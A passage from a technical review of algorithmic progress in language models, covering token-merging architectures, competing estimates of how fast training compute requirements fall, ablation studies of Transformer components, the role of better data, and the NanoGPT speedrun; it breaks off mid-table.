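During generation, the model must place each cut before the next bytes are available. BLT and H-Net can do this because their cuts depend only on earlier bytes, but BPE cannot, since it may split the same beginning of a word differently depending on how the word continues. Even with merging, the model must still produce each byte or token in turn. BLT runs its small decoder for every byte and the large Transformer only once per patch. Lan and colleagues' method runs the full model for every token, then replaces the cached entries of a completed phrase with a single entry, so only later steps need less computation.

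When a model serves many users at once, some of the texts in a batch have reached a cut at any given step and need the large network, while others need only the small one. Some of the chips' capacity may then go unused, which makes the saving in time smaller than the saving in operations.

Training has a similar problem, because texts of equal length in bytes produce different numbers of groups. Hwang and colleagues warn that a batch that happens to produce too many groups can exceed a chip's memory. Pagnoni and colleagues put the same number of groups in each batch to use the large Transformer efficiently. The number of bytes then varied, so they padded or cut each sequence to 24,000 bytes, although the average was 16,000.

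Merging can also lose information. The average of 2 and 8 is the same as the average of 4 and 6, so later layers can't recover the original pair from the average alone. Skip connections restore the details for the final layers, but the inner layers, which do most of the computation, still have only one vector per group. The loss can get worse on unfamiliar text. Huang and colleagues found that their model sometimes merged far too much when the test data differed from the training data, and its performance dropped significantly. They reduced the problem by randomly changing uncertain cuts during training.

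Starting from bytes can preserve details that ordinary tokens hide. BLT scored 54.1 on a test of spelling and of editing letters and words, compared with 27.5 for the model with Llama 3's tokenizer, but BLT was worse at inserting and deleting whole words.

As far as public reports show, no leading deployed language model merges tokens between its layers. Limisiewicz and colleagues still describe BPE as the dominant method in modern models. DeepSeek-V4 comes closest among the leading open models, but it compresses tokens only inside attention, and its feed-forward networks still process every token. Developers of closed models publish much less about their designs, so some may already use merging.

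## Estimating the rate of progress from past models

Single changes to the architecture bring modest gains, about 1.16× for Kimi Linear and perhaps 1.25× for H-Net, but estimates for the field as a whole range from about 3× to 60× a year. Most of these estimates come from data on released models rather than from experiments. Researchers use the models' training compute, performance and release dates to work out how much less compute later models needed to reach the same performance.

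Researchers can estimate the rate of progress from past models in two main ways. They can fit a scaling law that includes the date as well as the size of the model and its dataset, or they can pick a level of performance, find the least compute that had reached it by each date, and draw a line through those points.

### Adding time to a scaling law

Epoch AI's estimate that the required compute halves about every eight months comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gathered about 400 language models and could use 231, published between 2012 and 2023. For each, they needed the publication date, number of parameters, amount of training data and perplexity on one of three standard test texts.

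They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and replaced the number of parameters N and the amount of data D with "effective" values that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. A later model counts as if it had more parameters and more data than it has, and the growth rates g_N and g_D determine how much more. The preferred version leaves out the floor E because the data were not sufficient to estimate it precisely. Adding it back hardly changed the result.

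The fitted values imply that g_N is about 0.06 a year and g_D about 0.90. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of these rates, 0.96, which is a factor of e^0.96 ≈ 2.6 a year. The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves every ln 2 / 0.96 ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Refitting the formula to random resamples of the data gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This corresponds to effective compute growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4.

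Nearly all of this gain appears to come from data, but the split between data and parameters is unreliable. Resamples that give a higher rate for data tend to give a lower one for parameters, so only the sum is reasonably certain. The method also can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

The choice of formula adds uncertainty. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions and pooled the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit. The median was similar, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. They also warn against extending the trend over many years. The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, yet no two models in their data differed in efficiency by as much as 10,000-fold.

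The published interval has since widened. In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, lists the result as 3× a year with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×, after a recalculation with updated data. That corresponds to a halving time of 2 to 21 months. He also reports that Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, found an error in the paper's code, but correcting it changed the numbers little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the narrower range of 2× to 6× a year.

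### The least compute for a given score

Hernandez and Brown used the other method, counting the operations later networks needed to match AlexNet. This method requires no scaling law, but the estimate depends on which model is chosen as the target. Ho and colleagues tried it in an appendix and found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, while the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, another 2019 model, halved every 14.9 months.

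Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why the estimated rate of progress depends so much on the performance target. Early methods can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, which makes algorithms seem to have contributed little. They might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a very hard one, which makes algorithms seem to explain everything. Estimates can vary about tenfold for this reason.

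In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied the method to models from 2023 to 2025, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose index then averaged ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, he did the following:

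1. Find all models that reached the score.
2. Keep those that used less compute than any earlier model in the group.
3. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fit a line.

The slope gives the yearly fall in compute. Five of his twelve results show how much it varies:

| Score | Models on the line | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× |
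| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1× |

The median of the twelve is 16× a year. Scher calculated a weighted mean of 57×, which he rounds to 60×, using weights he chose by judgement. He expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

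As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of about 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it takes more compute to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

One critic objected that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. Many people believe that their developers made up for weaker methods by using much more compute. When such a model is the first to reach a score, the next developer to match it will seem to have made a huge advance. For example, the line for a score of 45 starts with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute, though algorithms are unlikely to have improved that much in a week.

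Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. He also pointed to rates of 17× to 26× at scores of 30, 35 and 40, where neither model is on the line. The critic accepted that the claim had been wrong, but still thought a method whose results range from 2× to 30,000× was unreliable. That criticism seems fair to me for the mean, which a few extreme slopes can move a lot, but much less fair for the median.

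Scher and the critic then made predictions that were closer than their argument suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough to score 65 a year later, a 20-fold reduction. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³, a reduction of almost 13-fold, but thought the measure would overstate real progress. Current scores can't be used to check these predictions, because Artificial Analysis has evidently rescaled its index since then, with the much newer Kimi K3 scoring only 57.1.

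### Catch-up and frontier progress

Scher's lines measure catch-up progress, since every point after the first is a model matching a score that another had already reached. Frontier progress is harder to measure because isolating what this year's methods add would require training a model with last year's methods and this year's budget. Researchers usually estimate how that model would perform by extending a scaling curve for the old methods.

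Suppose the best model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A year later, a smaller company matches it with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, partly by training on its outputs, so catch-up progress is 20×. Meanwhile, the leading developer uses another 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods, so frontier progress is only 3×. Followers also benefit from knowing that a result is possible, and often from knowing roughly how the leader achieved it.

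*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that better methods mattered a lot for small, efficient models but only modestly for the leading ones. The least compute used to reach a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period studied, or 8,000-fold when the analysis included small developers. For the leading models, training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the estimated gains from better methods, whether shared across the field or particular to one company.

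The 2024 scaling-law estimate uses the same growth factors for models of every size. It therefore treats the rates of catch-up and frontier progress as equal and can't measure them separately.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Developers' models soon score close to 100% on most benchmarks, which makes it hard to follow capability for more than a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units. The score of a model on a benchmark is

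score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α a slope that says how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score 17% and GPT-5 would score 93%. On one with a difficulty of 0 and the same slope, both would score over 99%, so the result would give almost no information about which is better. Models tested on both benchmarks link the two, making it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

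Ho and colleagues fitted all the values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. To fix the units, they gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The fit uses no information about dates or compute, yet the capability of the best models rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year.

To find how much of this came from algorithms, they related capability to training compute F:

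C = k × ln F + b

The coefficient k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta models (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because the models in a family differ in size but use the same methods. The average was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. With that value of k, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models that were not distilled. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

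This comes closer to measuring frontier progress than Scher's lines do, but it depends heavily on k. The estimate is 5× with k from the first Llama family, 4× with Llama 2 and 20× with Llama 3.1. If extra compute brings little, as it seems to in the Llama 3.1 family, better algorithms have to explain more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues also tried several other approaches:

| Approach | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
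|---|---|---|
| k from the Llama families, most capable models (main estimate) | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| The same, but following the models with the highest b | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| The main estimate with distilled models included | 5× | not given for the average |
| k from all models together, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| k from all models together, models with the highest b | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× |
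| Least compute for a fixed capability | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |
| One regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× |

The two estimates with k from all models are probably too low. Later models have both more compute and better algorithms, so a simple line through all of them attributes some of the algorithmic gains to compute. The regression in the last row is meant to separate the two, but they have grown together too closely for it to do so reliably. The fixed-capability method has the same weakness as Scher's. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, this implies that algorithms become 5¹² (about 244 million) times more efficient per year.

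### Unknown compute

Leading developers seldom publish how much compute they use, so most estimates for closed models are outsiders' guesses. Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share even their loss curves. If outsiders overestimate the compute of recent models, they will underestimate the rate of progress, and vice versa.

Random errors can also bias the fixed-score method, because it picks the model with the lowest compute at each date. A model whose compute is greatly underestimated will end up on the line, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out, unless it was the first to reach the score. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200× a year because of wrong figures for two small models. Leaving out closed models can also change the slope. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and may have used less compute, but it was left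 out for lack of a good estimate. The line would have been less steep with o1 as the starting point.

### Training for the benchmark

Developers can train a model for the kinds of questions that appear in well-known benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its general ability. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which a leading laboratory had published results with benchmarks on which none had. They estimated models to be only 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, about as much as the best models gain in two and a half months, and the difference could easily be chance. But with k at 0.168, 0.12 units is equivalent to doubling the training compute, so even a small bias in the scores can noticeably change an estimate of efficiency.

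The rate also seems to depend on the subject. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores reachable with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted these limits to earlier models and checked them against later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the later models stayed within the old limits about as often as predicted, with an error below 2%, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. These results are hard to reconcile with a gain of 6× or more a year on every kind of task, although counting how many models exceed a limit is a fairly coarse test.

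### Later training and reasoning models

The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining. Later estimates use benchmark scores, which include the benefits of reinforcement learning, but their compute figures mostly exclude that training. Scher thinks reinforcement learning used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for most of the models he used, with exceptions such as Grok 4. As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, leaving it out will make progress look faster than it is.

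Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from the first reasoning models as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute a model like GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much as GPT-4o had used. Two mathematics tests and a comparison of two Claude models also gave gains of roughly 10×, though individual results ranged from 1× to 100×.

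This is a large gain for a change that probably added less than 20% to training compute, but only about half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the training itself. The rest came from letting the model think for longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. Some tasks, such as guessing where a photograph was taken, hardly benefited. Ho and Berg also had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on.

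A single tenfold gain spread over two years multiplies the yearly rate from pretraining by about 3.2, so it can account for much of a high yearly rate. Such a gain also makes a constant rate less plausible. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. Some of the difference between the 3× estimate, based on models up to 2023, and Scher's 16× may therefore be a real acceleration. The ECI trend alone can't show this, because growth in compute also raises the score.

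### Differences between laboratories

The scaling-law method treats all models published at the same time as equally efficient. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can bias the estimate in either direction, because developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are.

For the data term of the scaling law, the rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by the exponent β, which measures how much additional data helps. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes their advantage to the data, so it overestimates β and underestimates the rate of progress. But a laboratory with better algorithms may need less data to release a leading model. If such laboratories do use less, the fit underestimates β and overestimates the rate.

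Whitfill suspects the second case, because controlled experiments give a β of about 0.37, whereas the 2024 paper has 0.04. As a first approximation, that would mean the paper overstates the rate about ninefold. The required compute would then halve about every six years instead of every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 1.1× a year.

That correction is probably too large. The experiments measured how fast loss falls towards a floor, but the main 2024 fit has no floor, and the floor makes up most of the loss in modern models. Ho and colleagues found similar exponents when they added a floor, though, so its absence may not be the main reason the results differ. They think the results differ because most of their models are small, and the older and newer scaling laws have similar slopes in that range. Whitfill himself says the two results could differ for many reasons.

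His simulations still show how sensitive the method is. He generated artificial data in which efficiency grew by 45% a year. When he gave algorithm quality and dataset size a correlation of 0.5, the method estimated growth of 16.5% a year, and with a correlation of −0.5 it estimated 93%. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

The objection about Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 concerns the same problem. If a line starts with a model from an inefficient laboratory and ends with one from an efficient laboratory, its slope reflects both the difference between the laboratories and progress over time. Estimating k within one family of models avoids part of the problem, because all the models share the same methods, but it leaves fewer models to work with. The main 2025 estimate takes its k from just 12 models, all from one company. Controlled experiments can give better estimates,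 because the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets.

### A best guess of 10× a year

In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the evidence shoddy but thinks algorithmic efficiency probably improves several-fold a year, because different approaches all support that conclusion. He notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, and that results from GPT models without reasoning suggest a gain of 2× to 5× a year on that test. He also lists an estimate of 3× (2× to 40×) from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

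Ho's own best guess is that efficiency improves 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This counts all training compute, including what developers use after pretraining. Over three years, the low end of that interval would reduce the compute needed 8-fold and the high end 125,000-fold, so a forecaster who uses only the central figure hides most of the uncertainty.

Later papers mostly reuse existing estimates. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) cites a range of 3× to 60× a year to argue that limits on training compute will become harder to enforce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses the 8.4-month halving time with its original interval, along with a price-based estimate of 3.22× a year. The price-based estimate includes recent models, but the 8.4-month figure covers pretraining up to 2023 and can't reflect what reasoning models added.

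## Which innovations account for the gains

The scaling-law trend implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train in roughly a decade, but it doesn't show which changes were responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the total by testing individual improvements, most of which saved little compute. The move to the Transformer, an old change, probably accounts for more of the gain than all the others combined.

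### Removing one improvement at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove one component from a model, or put an older one back, and measure how much worse the result is. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters that read sequences of 128 tokens. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions could reach. At that loss, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

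| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer non-linear step in the feed-forward network (SwiGLU for GeLU) | 1.17× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44× |
| Normalising the numbers before each part of a layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Simpler normalisation (RMSNorm for LayerNorm) | 1.09× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the optimiser | 1.67× |
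| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

These gains can't be multiplied together to find their combined effect. When the researchers put back four older components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, whereas multiplying the losses measured for each component separately gives a factor of 3.55. The older components seem to work better with one another than with modern ones.

The changes between an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer, and a modern Transformer also produced a smaller combined gain than their separate gains predict. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. Multiplying 7.9× by rough estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts models (2×), better data (3×) and better tokenizers (1.6×) gives about 76×, which is still 290 times too small to account for the overall gain.

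### A lead that grows with compute

An LSTM is a recurrent network. It reads one token at a time and carries what it has read forward in a fixed-size memory, rather like a linear-attention layer. To see whether the Transformer's advantage depends on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a curve to the rest, with C as training compute in FLOP:

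- Transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093
- LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

Ten times as much compute cuts the Transformer's remaining loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. To match the Transformer's improvement, the LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute (10^(0.093/0.067)) instead of ten. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its own compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

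A Transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the newer components save about the same share of compute at every scale. They found the same for the choice of optimiser.

The other scale-dependent change they identified is Chinchilla scaling. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most additional compute into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate. The two rules give similar results at moderate budgets, but the gap widens as compute grows. By the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, the newer rule improves efficiency by about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and 7× at 10²³.

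That formula uses the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, the calculation gives about 2.4× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP instead of 3.7×. The calculation also assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice, but for many models, outsiders don't know whether they did.

### Adding up to 3,360×

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute budget of a notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, they compare them on a logarithmic scale:

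| Change | Gain | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers that follow the 2020 scaling advice | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and newer components | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The first version of the paper had a total of 6,930×, and some later work still uses that version's figures. The current total leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could each explain part of it.

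If this account is right, much of the measured progress came from applying more compute to old ideas. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the Transformer's lead over the LSTM would have kept growing even if nobody had invented anything after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in compute. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary Transformers.

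Developers with small budgets would also have gained much less than those with large ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total efficiency gain might be only about 20× over a decade, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the 2023 figure lies five orders of magnitude beyond them. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by ±25%, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, and scale-dependent changes still made up most of it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls the extrapolation heroic and adds that the scale dependence might itself change with scale.

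The LSTMs' recurrent layers were also very small. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, the vocabulary table takes up about 19.3 million of the largest model's 20.5 million parameters, which leaves about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and nobody has made a comparable effort for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might fall behind more slowly. The Transformer's growing lead seems fairly well supported, but the 352× figure could easily be several times too high or too low.

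### Tests at two model sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already suggested dividing innovations by whether their gains depend on compute. They estimated the Transformer's gain from the original 2017 translation experiments. The best earlier English-to-German model had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of over 20×. Another comparison gave about 50×. Gundlach and colleagues' curves give a moderately higher gain of 77× at 2017 budgets.

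Sanderson and colleagues then trained small GPT-2-style models with about 50 and 110 million parameters. They measured each gain by the number of training steps needed to match the loss of a model without the change:

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (all heads share keys and values) | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
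| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| The last three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The researchers had expected multi-query and sparse attention to do better at larger scale. Both did, but they only went from harmful to neutral. The supposedly compute-independent changes did worse at the larger size, and their combined gain fell by almost half. Two sizes this close together can't establish a trend, and the runs stopped after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in full training. The sparse-attention result at the larger size is also doubtful, because the paper lists a lower final loss for it than for the unmodified model, which should mean a gain above 1.

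Sanderson and colleagues use published results to estimate a much larger gain for sparse attention, 4.8× to 7×. The 7× figure is an average of Native Sparse Attention's speedups at 65,536 tokens. Those speedups are for attention alone, so the figure does not belong in a total for whole training runs.

### Mixture-of-experts models and tokenizers

Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, which are hard to train at very small sizes. They took a gain of at most 2× from earlier comparisons and assumed it was the same at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* disputes both choices. It cites one scaling study that found a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain kept growing with compute. The two estimates differ too much to give a usable number, but a growing gain would strengthen the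 case that most progress depends on scale. It would also mean that the Transformer's estimated share of the total gain is somewhat too high.

The paper cites a finding that an inefficient tokenizer can raise training costs by 68%, though it leaves this out of the 3,360×. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the 68% overstates the gain from better tokenizers. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he points out that the figure seems to come from using a tokenizer built on English text for several languages. He found that compression differed by only 0–15% between GPT-2's tokenizer and a recent one, depending on the type of text.

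### Better data and distillation

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and their designs look fairly similar. Yet at Ho's best guess of 10× a year, training would have become about a million times more efficient in that time. Epoch AI's essay therefore gives weight to Beren Millidge's argument that much "algorithmic" progress is really progress in data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now spend billions of dollars on heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want the model to do well.

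Distillation can produce especially large gains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. This is an efficiency gain of more than 30×, excluding the compute used to train BERT. Including it, the first distilled model took 103% as much compute as BERT alone, so gains of this kind mostly count as catch-up progress.

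Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the data explanation directly. They chose public model recipes (GPT-2 to OLMo-2) and public datasets (OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb) for the years 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of these with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since losses on different datasets are not comparable. At the largest budget, the newest data gave a gain of 12.0× and the newest recipe gave 3.7×.

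Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, compared with the 44× that the two gains would give together if they were independent. The gains from data and recipes seem to overlap, much as those from the components did in the ablations.

The result also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a dataset that includes patents, code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Careful filtering may matter less for large models. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped when compute was limited but hurt performance when there was enough of it.

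Better training data and scale dependence mostly explain different measurements, so they conflict less than they seem to. The 22,000× trend comes from perplexity on fixed test texts, and Byrnes argues that better training data lowers perplexity only slightly. Better data can, however, raise benchmark scores a great deal. A 12× data gain on benchmarks is therefore compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' account of loss, and it may partly explain why benchmark-based estimates such as Scher's are so much higher.

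In the comments on Byrnes's post, a reader listed newer methods that the paper did not test. One of the paper's authors replied that it was meant to account only for Epoch AI's trend up to 2023. The authors consider reinforcement learning, long-context methods and the newer Muon optimiser important, but these were outside the paper's scope.

### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes divides progress since 2018 into five kinds:

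- Better learning algorithms, such as architectures and optimisers, have probably given less than 10× beyond the Transformer itself, or about 30% a year.
- Methods that make long contexts practical are probably very important, but he has no number for them.
- Software that uses the chips better can save a lot at first, but it has a ceiling, since no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time.
- Better data, including distillation, has clearly helped on benchmarks, by an unknown amount.
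- Changes such as reinforcement learning and the ability to process images add abilities that he does not think efficiency can measure.

Byrnes revised the post in February 2026 after criticism. The earlier version put the first category at 3–5× and had no separate category for long contexts. The commenter who pointed to untested methods had listed 15 from recent Chinese models. The same commenter noted that large training runs have used between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak speed since 2019, with no strong upward trend. Byrnes took this as a sign that software engineers work hard mainly to keep utilisation from falling as clusters grow.

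Byrnes checked his breakdown against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a roughly 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests that this could be 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from software and 8× from data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the exercise shows only that his breakdown is possible.

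Another commenter questioned whether Epoch AI's method attributes gains from growing compute to better algorithms, because the data include many models from after 2018, of different sizes and dates. If newer models were no better than older ones with the same compute, the commenter argued, the fit should show no progress. The objection is fair in principle, but compute and date rose together so closely that it is hard to separate their effects.

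### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants have eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, with a model that uses no more than about 124 million parameters per token, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The baseline run in May 2024 took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and cut the time to about 86 seconds, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) reports a further record of 81.2 seconds in May 2026, 33 times as fast as the baseline.

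METR used an AI model to sort the records by where each idea came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7× gain, adapted ones 3.0× and new inventions 1.6×. The most important invention was Muon, an optimiser that developers have since used for much larger models such as Kimi K2.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach, who led the paper on origins, classified the records by type of change and found that architecture contributed most. This category includes new activation functions and extra connections between layers. The classification is rough because many records combine several changes and he had an AI model assign each record to one category.

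He estimates progress at 1.6× a year. The starting model is close to the 2019 GPT-2, so he spreads the gain of about 30× over seven years. Over the 22 months in which people set the records, the same gain would be about 6.5× a year. The lower rate better reflects progress in the field, since the early records mostly applied existing methods. His estimate rises to about 2.2× a year if he includes a rough tenfold gain from better data and better use of it.

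The contest measures time, but most of the gain came from doing less computation. In the early records, which BlinkDL reproduces in *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, the time fell from 45 to 7.8 minutes by November 2024, a factor of 5.8, and the number of training tokens fell from 10 billion to 1.7 billion, a factor of 5.9. Gundlach estimates that faster execution contributed only about 1.1× over the whole contest.

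This must be a net figure. Upgrading PyTorch alone cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes, which is already a 1.09× speedup, so other changes probably made each operation slower. The starting code was also well optimised and already used FlashAttention. For 2019 to 2024, Gundlach attributes a factor of about 2.25 to faster execution, with a very wide margin of error.

**Changes to attention.** A switch to FlexAttention, a software tool for running attention patterns efficiently, gave a 30% speedup in one record. For later records, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists the approximate time saved by each of 16 changes between July and October 2025, about 28 seconds in all:

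| Change | Seconds saved |
|---|---|
| Short attention windows that grow during training | 4 |
| FlashAttention-3 | 3 |
| A gate on each attention head | 0.5 |
| 13 other changes | about 20 |

Changes to attention account for about a quarter of the saving. Only the first change reduces the number of comparisons between tokens. FlashAttention-3 runs the same comparisons faster, and the gate helps the model learn. Another attention gate, in the May 2026 record, also helped the model learn and cut training by 30 steps.

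Some of the contest's gains do not carry over fully to larger models. The organisers applied the methods of October 2024 to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense test at 2.5 times lower cost than an earlier replication. The same methods had already given a gain of about 3.5× on the contest's own, smaller model.

### How much comes from cheaper long sequences

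None of these studies measures the value of cheaper long sequences:

| Study | What it covers | What it leaves out | Long sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
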